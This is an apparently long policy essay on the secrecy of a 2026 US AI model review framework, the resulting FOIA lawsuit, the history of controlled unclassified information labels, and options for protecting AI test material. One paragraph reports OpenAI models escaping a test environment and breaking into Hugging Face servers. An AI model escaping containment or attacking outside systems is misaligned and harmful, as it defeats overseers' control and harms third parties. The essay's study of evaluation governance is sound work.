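President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. Section 3(a) calls for a "classified benchmarking process" to assess models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The agencies may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

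Section 3(b) calls for a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and help choose those partners. The section requires confidentiality and nondisclosure terms for the government's access, but it doesn't describe the framework itself as classified. Section 3(c) adds that nothing in this part of the order authorizes mandatory licensing.

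On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. Five Democratic senators recounted the episode in the U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), writing that the government had cited an undisclosed security concern, later described as a narrow jailbreak finding, and had negotiated the end of the restrictions out of public view. A jailbreak finding is test material, and outsiders had reason to want the details of this one because it had led to a worldwide shutdown before the public knew what it was.

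The administration also reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its test findings. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, responded in the U.S. Senate's *CAISI Letter* (2026) of June 26. He supported the effort to secure critical systems, praised the NSA's expertise and warned that adversaries could steal American technology. But he argued that open findings help other researchers, and asked the administration to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible".

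### An unclassified document that nobody could see

The order's deadline fell at the start of August. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported on August 3 that the framework was complete and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. A White House official declined to tell Axios what the framework contained or who had seen it, and said that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

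That is correct as a general statement. The government holds a lot of unclassified information that it has no duty to publish unless someone requests it under FOIA. But the official didn't cite a CUI category or any other legal control on the document.

That same day, the five senators asked six senior officials for an unclassified account within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. They wanted to know the standards for restricting a model, the legal authority, who would decide, how a company could contest a decision, and whether independent experts could take part in the benchmarking. The senators assumed that officials could explain the process publicly while keeping the most sensitive details in the annex.

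On August 4 the White House briefed invited companies on its AI framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies in the process would get the details. People briefed on the meetings still disclosed some of them. Quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), they said the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". It excludes models that anyone can download.

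On August 7, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that often litigates over public records, sent four agencies FOIA requests for the framework's text, legal basis, participants and terms of participation. The requests also covered GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that grew out of the same order. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) states that after three weeks no agency had produced a record or agreed to expedite the requests. The Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office, had replied that it could not answer within 20 days because of limited resources.

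Protect Democracy sued on September 1 to obtain the rules around the tests. Its *Complaint* (2026) stated that the group was not seeking classified information and had not requested the benchmarks or thresholds. The complaint relied on the official's remark to Axios as an acknowledgment that the framework was unclassified.

The parties narrowed the request in a court filing on September 15, and the government gave its answer on October 30. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes this as a refusal despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September. The government's letter came with a Vaughn index, a list that describes each withheld record and the reason for withholding it. Protect Democracy had asked for one in Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All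 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), which summarizes the letter and index, the government withheld everything it found, 30 records totaling 60 pages:

| Record | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", July 31 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, May 24 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 emails and letters to AI companies naming trusted partners, June 25 to September 17 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

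The government cited the draft order as its record of the legal authority for both programs. It listed no record described as GOLD EAGLE's terms, and it said it could not reasonably separate any part of the 60 pages for release. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims as of November 6.

### The official's remark and the Exemption 1 claim

On August 3, a White House official described the framework as unclassified. On October 30, the government claimed an exemption for a document dated July 31 that applies only to classified information. These positions can both be correct only if someone classified the document, or part of it, after the official spoke. Bot Mutiny's summary of the index doesn't give the date or level of classification.

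The letter claims that unauthorized disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security", which doesn't settle the classification level. "Grave damage" is stronger than the "serious damage" standard for Secret but lacks the "exceptionally" in the standard for Top Secret. A judge will want to know who classified the document and when, and probably won't decide the case on that phrase.

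An anonymous remark to a reporter doesn't by itself defeat Exemption 1. Courts generally require an official, documented disclosure of the same specific information, and this official revealed nothing about the framework's contents. But the remark is evidence about the document's status in early August. The briefing for companies is also evidence if the people who read the framework there had no security clearances. The emails may also be evidence, because agencies normally send classified information only over approved systems.

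The government relies on the 2015 cyber information-sharing law for Exemption 3. The law's protections were due to expire on September 30 unless Congress extended them, but they continue to cover information shared before they expire, and every withheld record predates September 30. It is less clear whether the law covers these records at all, because it protects threat and vulnerability details that companies share with the government. A seven-page procedure that the government wrote could contain some of those details, but it is hard to see how all seven pages would qualify.

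Exemption 5 is difficult to apply too, because the framework is a finished policy rather than part of the discussion that came before it, and the government showed it to companies. The government also claims the privilege for presidential communications, which can cover final documents. In 2013, however, a federal judge in Washington ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on foreign development aid, ruling that the privilege didn't cover a final directive that had circulated well beyond the president's close advisers. That precedent won't help Protect Democracy much if the framework is properly classified. The judge in this case can read the seven-page framework privately before deciding.

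The Exemption 4 claim for the emails looks stronger than the claims for the framework. The government says the names of trusted partners came from AI companies' confidential customer lists. Companies usually keep such lists private, and the government could use the exemption whether or not the names were classified.

### The arguments for and against secrecy

The White House has given little public explanation for withholding the framework. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports that the White House didn't respond when asked for its reasons, so the case for secrecy has to come mostly from the October letter and the order itself. Companies may share more with the government if it protects their customer lists and unreleased models. A foreign intelligence service could learn from a list of trusted partners which firms had early access to models that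 are unusually good at hacking. And if the framework reveals how close a model can come to the classified threshold without crossing it, a developer could aim just below that threshold.

These arguments support withholding some names and technical details, but they are weaker for basic facts such as which office makes the decision or how a company appeals it. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), 28 groups ranging from Americans for Prosperity to the Center for American Progress accepted that the government might have legitimate reasons to withhold portions of the framework. They still wanted its standards, requirements, structure and operational details made public. They argued that sharing the rules only with the largest companies puts smaller and open-source laboratories at a disadvantage, and that Congress needs to see the framework while it writes AI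 legislation.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to secret rules for such an important technology, according to Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Semafor reported a concern among companies that firms the White House hadn't briefed might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. The five senators feared that customers at home and abroad would turn to Chinese models if they couldn't predict when the government might restrict an American one.

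Other critics worried about favoritism. Protect Democracy argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) that the administration has pressured and retaliated against companies before, so the public shouldn't have to trust it to be fair. In October, Semafor's *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (2026) reported that two Democratic senators were asking how much the industry had influenced the rules. Outsiders can't confirm or dismiss these suspicions without the text of the rules and the list of participants.

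Protect Democracy's lawyers also cited the public reporting on a July incident in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By August 26, OpenAI had published a 37-page report, and the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research had published their own analysis, based on about 1,300 transcripts. The lawyers argued that independent evaluators now had no way to tell whether the federal review tests for the same failure. The example shows that investigators can study very sensitive transcripts and publish what they learned within weeks, though it doesn't prove that every government record is safe to release. A description of a review procedure should be easier to clear for publication than an account of an actual attack.

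### What a formal designation would have changed

If officials had designated the framework as CUI in July, they would have needed a Registry category. The customer lists fit proprietary business information reasonably well, but the review procedure has no obvious category, which would have encouraged officials to separate the lists from the procedure. The document would also have named the agency responsible for it. A company that received the framework as an authorized holder could have challenged the designation without going to court.

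If the framework had been designated only as CUI, the agencies would still have had no duty to publish it, and Protect Democracy would still have had to request it under FOIA. But the government couldn't have claimed Exemption 1. It would have had to rely on Exemptions 3 and 5, or classify the document and explain the change.

Classifying the framework from the start would have made Exemption 1 much easier to defend. The document would have carried a classification level, the classifier's name or position, a reason for classification, and a date or event for declassification. Company staff would have needed clearances to read it, which could have excluded many of the firms the White House wanted to recruit. Officials could have avoided excluding them by putting the sensitive details in a classified annex, much as the senators had suggested for their reply.

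A designation would also have made the consequences of a leak clearer. If the framework was classified, the people who described it to Axios on August 4 might have committed a crime. If it was CUI, they might have broken an agreement or the law its category is based on. If it was neither, they might have broken only a promise to the White House.

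## How consistently agencies have applied the rules

A formal designation would have settled some of the questions about the AI framework if officials had followed the rules in applying it. Officials have a poor record of labeling unclassified information. Before the CUI program, agencies rarely checked how staff used their own labels, and auditors have since found many of the same habits under the program.

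### Fifty-six labels

GAO's *Information Sharing* (2006) surveyed 26 agencies and found that together they used 56 labels for sensitive but unclassified information. The Department of Energy reported that its staff kept using 18 unofficial labels, including "Protected Battery Information". GAO asked about policies and did not examine marked documents, so the survey describes the agencies' stated rules, not how consistently staff applied them.

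Thirteen agencies used the label For Official Use Only, and they had at least five definitions of it. Other labels varied in the same way.

| Label | Agency | What it covered in 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| For Official Use Only | Defense | Anything unclassified that a FOIA exemption might cover |
| For Official Use Only | Homeland Security | Sensitive information that no statute or regulation categorized and whose release could harm privacy, federal programs or the national interest |
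| For Official Use Only | Housing and Urban Development | The department had no definition |
| Law Enforcement Sensitive | Commerce | Investigative data and the protection of senior officials |
| Law Enforcement Sensitive | Office of Personnel Management | Police information that could reveal sources, methods or evidence |
| Sensitive Security Information | Agriculture | Information that could harm federal operations, public health or the economy |
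| Sensitive Security Information | Transportation Security Administration | Information that could harm transportation security, invade privacy or reveal trade secrets |

Agencies also put different labels on the same information. GAO gave the example of a report on drug smugglers financing terrorism. Customs officers might mark it For Official Use Only and require that it be kept in a locked drawer, while the Drug Enforcement Administration might mark it "DEA Sensitive" and require more protection. A local police department that received both copies would have to follow two sets of rules.

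Confusion of this kind made agencies reluctant to share information. Eleven of the 26 agencies worried that recipients would not protect it. The worry had some basis, since Homeland Security had found that documents it gave to state and local partners sometimes ended up on public websites. The Department of Transportation said it lost time working out whether other departments' rules were strict enough for its files.

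Of the 20 agencies that said who could apply labels, 13 let any employee use at least one. At NASA, about 20,000 civil servants and 80,000 contract employees could restrict a document. Twelve of 23 agencies had no policy on training the people who applied labels, and 18 of 23 had no procedure for checking their decisions afterwards. Only two set time limits on labels: five years at the Postal Service and ten at the Department of Agriculture.

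The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the label "Select Agent Sensitive Information" for records of which laboratories held regulated pathogens and toxins. Its name sounds closer to a virology test than the other labels do, but it would not have covered an answer key about laboratory methods.

### A harm test without supervision

GAO's *Managing Sensitive Information* (2006) looked more closely at Official Use Only, which the Department of Energy created in 2003, and the Pentagon's For Official Use Only, which dated from 1968. Both labels applied only to information that could cause foreseeable harm to governmental, commercial or private interests and that fell under a FOIA exemption. On paper, this harm test made both labels stricter than CUI.

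Neither department required employees to take training before they marked documents, and neither checked the markings. A department official told GAO that Energy alone had many millions of pages of Official Use Only material. Because neither department kept a list of its marked documents, GAO could not draw a sample, so it reported no error rate.

Whether people received training depended on where they worked. Most of the roughly 10,000 contractor employees at Sandia National Laboratories had to complete it every year, but very few of the staff at the Department of Energy's Oak Ridge office had received any.

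One good practice at Energy was a stamp with spaces for the employee's name, the date, the FOIA exemption and any guidance used. GAO wanted the Pentagon to make its staff write down the exemption too. The Pentagon refused, arguing that people would copy a wrong exemption into later documents and that officials handling FOIA requests might trust it without a proper review. Those risks are real, but an auditor can hardly judge a decision when the document gives no reason for it.

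The stamp did not prevent misuse either. In 2005 Energy was withholding new estimates of the cost and length of the nuclear waste cleanup at Hanford, in Washington State, a project with a history of overruns. It had marked the document "Business Sensitive", a label that the department did not recognize and had no rules for. Energy agreed to most of GAO's recommendations but rejected regular reviews of whether old documents still needed their labels, saying that these would mainly correct "a small error rate". It is unclear how the department knew the rate was small, since it had not been checking its documents.

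The same department handled classified documents much better. In July 2006 the Center for Effective Government's *Reports Show the Good and Bad in Agency Classification Procedures* (2006) summarized two further studies in which GAO praised Energy's "systematic training, comprehensive guidance, and rigorous oversight" of classification and criticized the Pentagon's inconsistency. Energy evidently knew how to run a careful marking system but had not made the same effort for unclassified material.

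### How one system replaced the labels

President George W. Bush introduced the term "Controlled Unclassified Information" in a 2008 memorandum that covered only information about terrorism. The next year President Obama asked a task force led by the Attorney General and the Homeland Security Secretary whether to extend the framework. The CUI Task Force (2009) reported that the executive branch had "over 107" separate systems for sensitive but unclassified information, according to its summary, or at least 130, according to a later chapter. It found that many agencies lacked effective training, oversight and accountability, and that this led to a tendency to protect too much. It also found that people sometimes mistook a label for a legal reason to withhold a document from the public, Congress or the courts.

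Eleven of the 12 agencies on the task force wanted CUI to cover all sensitive unclassified information. They pointed out that an official often can't tell whether a file relates to terrorism, and that the answer can change. The State Department dissented because it wanted the marking to identify only terrorism information.

Executive Order 13556 adopted the majority's view in November 2010, but defined CUI more narrowly than the CUI Task Force had proposed. The task force would have let a department control information under its own policy if there was a "compelling requirement" to do so. The order does not allow this, so Homeland Security's catch-all definition of For Official Use Only would no longer be enough to justify control.

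This change is also why so little of version A qualifies. In 2006, any Homeland Security employee could have marked all 300 of the virologists' answers For Official Use Only, rather than just twelve, and many people would have thought that sensible. The reform removed many arbitrary labels, but it also removed a quick way to protect new and dangerous material.

The Registry has 126 categories, more than twice the number of labels GAO counted before the reform. But a police department can now consult one public list instead of each agency's private definitions, and only CUI Specified has special handling rules.

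The change also took much longer than planned. The task force wanted agencies that shared terrorism information to finish by May 2013 and all others by May 2016. The detailed regulation did not appear until 2016, and the Pentagon issued its own instruction in March 2020. US Space Command started its program in April 2023, after auditors visited and found it had none.

### Error rates at the Pentagon

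Those auditors, from the DoD Office of Inspector General, visited ten parts of the department for their *Audit of the DoD's Implementation and Oversight of the Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023) and checked 300 documents from the nine that had a CUI program. They looked for the CUI header and footer and for the designation block, the group of lines on the first page that begins with "Controlled by".

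| Part of the department | Documents checked | No header and footer | No designation block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army Combined Arms Support Command | 44 | 44 | 44 |
| Air Force 363d Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance Wing | 45 | 33 | 34 |
| Navy Carrier Strike Group One | 36 | 32 | 32 |
| Marine Corps logistics systems office | 43 | 18 | 18 |
| Special Operations Command headquarters | 24 | 4 | 3 |
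| Space Force 11th Delta Operations Squadron | 17 | 3 | 6 |
| Office of Local Defense Community Cooperation | 12 | 3 | 4 |
| Defense Threat Reduction Agency | 43 | 1 | 2 |
| Director, Operational Test and Evaluation | 36 | 1 | 2 |
| **Total** | **300** | **139 (46%)** | **145 (48%)** |

The sample was not statistically random, so the totals don't give an error rate for the whole Pentagon. The three offices at the top of the table account for 109 of the 139 missing headers, and officials at all three partly blamed software. Their databases and templates still inserted For Official Use Only, or offered no way to choose CUI. Some Air Force staff could not correct the standard templates even when they knew the marking was wrong.

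Three offices (Threat Reduction, Operational Test and Evaluation, and Local Defense Community Cooperation) used a computer system to track who had taken CUI training. Headers were missing from 5 of their 91 documents, or about 5%, compared with 64% at the other six offices. The tracking may not explain the difference. Offices that keep good training records are probably careful about other things too, and Threat Reduction did well on marking even though 10 of the 45 employees sampled there had no current certificate.

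Across all ten organizations, 84 of 372 people (23%) lacked a current training certificate. Half of those 84 worked at Space Command, which did not yet require the training. Some of the others had taken the wrong course, which covered only three of the eleven required subjects.

Emails were marked even less consistently. The auditors picked 370 people, assigned each a random date and had administrators search that day's sent mail for words such as "CUI" and "FOUO". They found 31 emails containing CUI, of which 27 had no CUI header and footer. The true figure could be higher, because a keyword search usually misses emails whose senders gave no sign that the contents were sensitive.

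A later review suggested that marking had not improved much. The Pentagon now publishes figures reported by its components, which show that 9% of more than 48,000 documents from 2023 and 11% of 26,000 from 2024 had no designation block. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *DoD Policy and Training on Dissemination Controls for Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2026) compared these figures with more than 100 documents collected during four evaluations of military aid to Ukraine. It grouped repeated orders and reports into 40 types of document, of which 28 (70%) had no block or still used the old label.

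Neither set of documents is representative. The inspector general's came from a single operation, where people were often in a hurry, and the components were assessing themselves. But the gap is wide enough to cast some doubt on self-reported figures.

The other twelve types all had a block and a limit on distribution. Eight had FED ONLY or FEDCON, which by definition exclude Congress, although a National Archives official had told the auditors that the program never intended to exclude it. The inspector general thought poor guidance was partly responsible. The training course listed "None" as an option without explaining when to choose it, and the department's website counted a blank line as a marking error. Employees who wanted to avoid an error therefore had a reason to fill in the line, and most of the options were restrictions.

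The Pentagon agreed to make "None" the default and has corrected part of its website. Seven of the eight recommendations that the 2023 audit made to the responsible under secretary were still open in January 2026.

Both reviews mainly checked formal compliance. The offices had already identified the 300 documents in the 2023 audit as CUI, so the auditors could find missing marks but not documents that should never have been marked. The Senate committee that requested the audit had been worried about needless restriction, and there is still little evidence on that question.

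### Progress in the rest of the government

The National Archives' Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) collects a report from every agency each year. In its *FY 2019 Annual Report*, ISOO said that agencies were making progress and credited much of it to the senior officials in charge. ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) bases its assessment on agencies' descriptions of their own programs, along with some inspections. The Pentagon's experience is a reason to read such descriptions cautiously. ClearanceJobs, a news site for people with security clearances, described the program's progress in the fiscal 2024 report as a "slow-burn rollout".

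Intelligence agencies have had particular trouble applying the rules consistently. In May 2021 the Pentagon let the NSA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the National Reconnaissance Office keep using the For Official Use Only marking on information they sent to the rest of the intelligence community and to the congressional intelligence committees. According to the DoD Office of Inspector General, the Director of National Intelligence had not yet issued CUI guidance for the community, so switching would have left the four agencies marking the same information differently from their partners. The waiver was meant to keep markings consistent among intelligence agencies, but it made them inconsistent with those used elsewhere. It could also affect AI tests, because the NSA would probably exchange unclassified test material with CAISI.

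In June 2022 the White House began a review of the whole program and told agencies to consider pausing any overhaul of their information management. Three months later ISOO clarified that the existing rules still applied. The uncertainty lasted, at least formally, until September 2, 2026, when ISOO (2026) withdrew its guidance on the review and its 2020 notice on deadlines. The new notice sets no dates, but it states that all agencies must already have a program and lists what the program must include, such as training records and a self-inspection at least once a year.

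The notice is stricter than the regulation on one point. Agencies must now identify a date or event for decontrol "with all CUI", whereas the regulation excuses them if this is infeasible. If agencies comply, an AI test could not stay controlled indefinitely just because nobody had thought about when to release it.

### Contractors who can't tell what is controlled

The contractors who complained about inconsistent marking during the CMMC review have more at stake than federal employees, because the markings determine their costs. If CAISI doesn't tell the virologists which of the 300 answers are CUI, they can either protect them all under NIST SP 800-171, at great expense, or guess which ones need protection and risk breaking their contract.

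The 2023 audit suggests that problems often start inside the government. It found that three contractors generally applied the required markings, with some lapses, while the officials who managed their contracts did not consistently check whether the contractors had completed training. In response, an Army security chief complained that the Pentagon's instruction contained very little to help people identify CUI, whereas the department had issued a directive, an instruction and three manuals for classified information. The inspector general replied that the guidance was mostly sufficient to determine the required markings, and pointed to its detailed instructions and examples for headers, blocks and portion marks. That only partly answers the complaint, because people can know where to put a marking without knowing whether a document needs one.

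The January 2025 draft of the government-wide acquisition rule included a standard form for listing the CUI involved in a contract. ISOO now requires something similar of every agency, whatever happens to the rule. The agency must tell its main contractor which agency-supplied files are CUI, how the two will identify CUI that the contractor produces, and how the contractor can challenge a designation.

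For version A, the most important instructions are those about what the contractor produces, since CAISI would supply almost nothing and the virologists would write everything. A form completed at signing could not list twelve answers that don't exist yet, but it could say that a CAISI official will review each batch of fifty before anyone copies it to another system. It is uncertain whether agencies will write anything so specific. Many will be tempted to repeat the regulation's definition and leave the contractor to interpret it.

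### Which mistakes would recur with AI tests

Few employees can know 126 categories well. A category written for AI test material would spare evaluators most of the search, since they would have one definition to learn and could illustrate it with real test questions. They would still need other categories for some material. A transcript from an unreleased model, for example, may contain both a company's trade secrets and a dangerous procedure, and each would need its own category. Employees elsewhere in the government could ignore the new category.

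The lack of a harm test seems relatively unimportant, because Energy's and the Pentagon's old labels both had one, and "foreseeable harm" is so broad that an official could apply it to almost any internal document. A rule that covered any AI test material "that could be misused" would be too broad in the same way. A test as specific as UCNI's would work better, with guidance listing particular laboratory procedures and the details that matter.

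Training would be easier for AI tests than at the Pentagon or NASA, because perhaps a few dozen people would need to judge answer keys, and an agency could train and test all of them. But reviewers would fall behind on transcripts, which can contain thousands of answers. Software could add the markings instead, but this risks repeating the problem with the Pentagon's old templates. A cautious programmer might well have the software mark every transcript as controlled. Most of the markings would then be wrong, and a reviewer would have to justify removing each one.

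Another cause of inconsistency is that officials face almost no consequences for overmarking. An official may be blamed for a leak after leaving a dangerous answer unmarked, but will probably never hear about marking a harmless one. The CUI rule treats needless marking as misuse, yet the error figures that the DoD Office of Inspector General quotes from the Pentagon's website cover only missing blocks and missing details.

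AI evaluators would have additional reasons to overmark. Marking even harmless questions as controlled would be a convenient way to keep them out of training data. An agency might also want to hide a poor test or an embarrassing score. Trained reviewers would not remove these temptations, especially if they worked for the office that ran the test. Requiring reviewers to write a reason for each controlled answer, as Energy's stamp did for whole documents, would at least let others challenge the marking.

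Oversight failed in 2006 partly because nobody knew how many marked documents existed. An AI test set has a known number of items, so an inspector could pick 30 of version A's answers at random and ask a second virologist to judge them without seeing the first decision. That would measure both overmarking and missing marks, which the Pentagon's auditors did not do. It would be hard to find an inspector who understood virology and had no stake in the result.

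UCNI is the obvious model for a narrow category with trained reviewers, but the GAO's 2006 survey doesn't show that it worked better than other categories. The GAO found that the Department of Energy trained its UCNI reviewers but had no systematic process for reviewing their decisions. The survey therefore has no error rate for UCNI, and the reviewers may have made mistakes that went uncounted. The Pentagon had neither training nor systematic reviews for its own separate nuclear category, which had a nearly identical name.

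Energy's success with classified documents is better evidence, though indirect. For those documents, the department combined training with written guidance and regular inspections. The guidance also needs checking. In fiscal year 2024, ISOO examined nine classification guides from the Commerce Department, the State Department and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and found problems in eight. Three gave no specific reasons for classifying information or left too much of the decision to the person using the guide. An AI reviewer with such a guide would have to guess, even after good training.

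## Designs for a middle tier for AI test material

Even a trained reviewer with good guidance needs a rule to apply, and the government has none for most of version A's answer key. It has four options. CAISI could use existing CUI categories where they apply and protect the rest through contracts. The President or an agency could create a category for AI test material. Congress could pass a statute like the one that authorizes UCNI. Or the government could leave control to the people who write the tests and the companies whose models they test, which is largely what happens now.

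Few people have written about a middle tier for AI test material. Most published proposals address related problems, such as who may download a dangerous dataset or how much of an unreleased model an outside evaluator may see. But they have to settle the same questions of who decides, who gets access and who can object.

### Using the existing categories

Using the existing CUI categories requires no new law, because Executive Order 13556 and the law behind the applicable category already provide the legal basis. An official at the agency that commissions the test decides which items qualify, and the contract specifies how evaluators must protect them. Anyone with a lawful government purpose may see the material unless the agency restricts access with a dissemination list. The closest example in practice is NIST's promise to treat submissions to its AI evaluation program as CUI. Nobody appears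 to have published a fuller proposal, so the details here come from the CUI rule.

Contracts can cover some of what the CUI categories miss. CAISI could require the virologists to keep all 300 questions away from model developers, report any leak and delete their copies when the work ends. It would have to write these requirements, like the ban on training, as terms about rights in the data, and they would bind only the people who signed the contract.

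This design works best where a category already matches the danger. The Pentagon can protect a test of military hacking as controlled technical information, and the Department of Energy can protect questions about enrichment plants as UCNI. For virology, the main weakness is coverage. Only twelve answers are clearly controlled, so officials would be tempted to stretch a category to cover the rest, probably proprietary business information because its definition is broad. They would then be treating a dangerous document as a trade secret and would have trouble explaining who owned the secret.

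### A new CUI category

The National Archives can approve a category for AI test material only if a law, regulation or government-wide policy supports it. A regulation is possible in principle, but NIST writes standards and has almost no power to regulate. The Commerce Department bureau that regulates exports has that power, but its rules would create the same licensing problem that already makes it hard to share the twelve answers with British testers.

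A government-wide policy would be the quickest option. The White House budget office could issue a memorandum, as it did for privacy, or the President could amend Executive Order 14409 to require agencies to protect unclassified test material. Nobody seems to have proposed this publicly, so the version below is based on the CUI rule's requirements.

The policy could cover answer keys, grading rules, working jailbreaks, exploits and transcripts. For each item, an official would have to determine in writing that its release would make a chemical, biological or cyber attack significantly more likely. The policy would exclude overall scores, the number and type of questions and the grading method, because McCaslin and colleagues want developers to publish that information. Questions that are sensitive only because publication would spoil the test could have a separate label that expires when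 the testers retire the test. Agency staff would make the decisions under the usual CUI access rules.

The closest published attempt to sort AI test material by sensitivity is Thurnherr (2025), *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, which considers what the British and American institutes should give their counterparts in other countries. She asks whether the information is proprietary and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or increase security risks. She calls sharing evaluation standards and testing software a "no brainer". She classes results from unreleased models as "high trust" information, which the institutes should not share with the whole network of institutes by default. Detailed evaluation methods, including tested tasks, fall in a "gray area" because sharing them would help more institutes run tests, but a leak could show a malicious user how to bring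 out a model's dangerous abilities.

An answer key falls in that gray area, where Thurnherr recommends deciding case by case. A CUI category would need a firmer rule, because many employees would apply it.

Some agency would also have to maintain the list of recipients, a job no agency would take on during the bird flu dispute. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposed that Congress assign a coordinator to receive reports of dangerous AI capabilities and pass them to the agencies and companies that could defend against them, giving these defenders as much time as possible before the information became public. The scheme borrows from cybersecurity, where researchers often tell a software vendor about a flaw before announcing it. It covers findings about models rather than test questions, but a CUI category could use the same office, with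 findings released once the defenders had acted on them.

The main weakness of a category based only on policy is that it would not by itself exempt material from release under FOIA. Exemption 3 would not apply, because an executive order is not a statute. Unless another exemption applied, CAISI would have to release the answer key to anyone who requested it, even if the key was marked, encrypted and restricted to 20 people.

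Britain uses a category based on judgment. Its government classifies nearly all its routine information as OFFICIAL, below SECRET and TOP SECRET. Staff add the marking OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE when a leak could do more damage than usual and only people with a need to know should have the document. The AI Security Institute is part of a government department, so its staff work under this policy. A tester there can mark an answer key without first finding a statute or listed category that covers it, and could protect all 300 virology answers the day they were written.

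The British approach depends heavily on the person applying the label, a flaw that the CUI program was designed to correct. Like a CUI marking, the British marking doesn't exempt a document from freedom of information law. But Britain's Freedom of Information Act has an exemption for information that would be likely to endanger someone's health or safety, subject to a public interest test. The nearest American exemption covers only law enforcement records. Britain can therefore withhold an answer key because it is dangerous. For the United States to do so on that ground, a new CUI category would not be enough, and Congress would have to amend FOIA or pass a separate statute.

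### A statute modeled on UCNI

Congress could supply the missing exemption by passing a law for AI test material that copied the main parts of section 148 and expressly cited Exemption 3. A designated official or board would write guidance on which kinds of answers met a harm test like UCNI's, and trained reviewers would apply it to each item. People who needed particular answers for authorized work would get routine access, and other scientists could apply for limited access. Leakers would face fines and, for willful violations, prison. The responsible office would publish regular reports on what it had restricted and why.

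Nobody appears to have drafted such a statute for AI tests. The nearest proposal, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), would limit access to biological data that could teach an AI model to design more dangerous viruses. It cites Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, as evidence that such data matters. The developers left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the model did poorly on tasks involving human viruses. When researchers later trained it on human virus sequences, it improved, including at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity.

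Their proposal sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs):

| Level | Typical data | Access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nearly all biological data | Open |
| BDL-1 | Genomes and proteins of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed, with logs of use |
| BDL-2 | How animal viruses cross between species or evade diagnostic tests | Users with verified identities |
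| BDL-3 | How human viruses spread, cause disease or resist treatment | Approval for each use |
| BDL-4 | Virus variants that spread more easily, do more harm or evade immunity better than natural ones | Screening in advance |

The virologists' answer key would probably be BDL-0, because written advice about a failed procedure isn't one of the listed kinds of data. The levels depend on what a model could learn from a dataset, but the answer key is dangerous because a person could follow it. An AI test statute would therefore need its own definitions but could use much of the proposed governance.

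Bloomfield and colleagues object to rules that ask scientists whether a harmful result is "reasonably anticipated", because people apply such phrases differently. UCNI's harm test contains similar wording. Bloomfield and colleagues would instead specify the family of virus, the property under study and the amount of data. For an AI test, the equivalent would be a list of procedures and the steps in each that stop most amateurs. Reviewers could apply such a list more consistently, but it would not cover an answer about an unlisted procedure, however dangerous the answer was.

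They also want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. Researchers would classify their own projects before collecting data, local committees would check the classifications, and the Board would review the most worrying work itself. Everyone would get a decision by a guaranteed deadline and could appeal to an independent body. The deadline and appeals respond to complaints about the National Institutes of Health, whose committees can take months to grant access to genetic data. A separate board makes sense for AI as well, because CAISI would have a conflict of interest if it commissioned tests, published their scores and decided what to keep secret.

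For BDL-3 and BDL-4, users would work in trusted research environments. These are secure systems where researchers bring their code to the data and take away only results that someone has checked. England's OpenSAFELY does this with health records. An outside scientist could run an AI test's questions on a new model and see the scores without receiving the answer key. The model would have to run inside the environment, which needs a lot of computing power and a developer willing to put it there. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge the expense and want Congress to pay to build a shared system.

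Critics worry that such rules would restrict too much. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, praises the proposal but suggests that it might have restricted much of the early research on the virus, such as studies of which mutations helped it enter human cells. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. This exception answers much of the objection, but it can apply only after someone recognizes the outbreak. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), the version of the proposal in *Science*, adds that governments should regularly reassess the restrictions. An AI statute would also need an outbreak exception, because advice on growing a new virus is most useful to public health laboratories when the virus is spreading.

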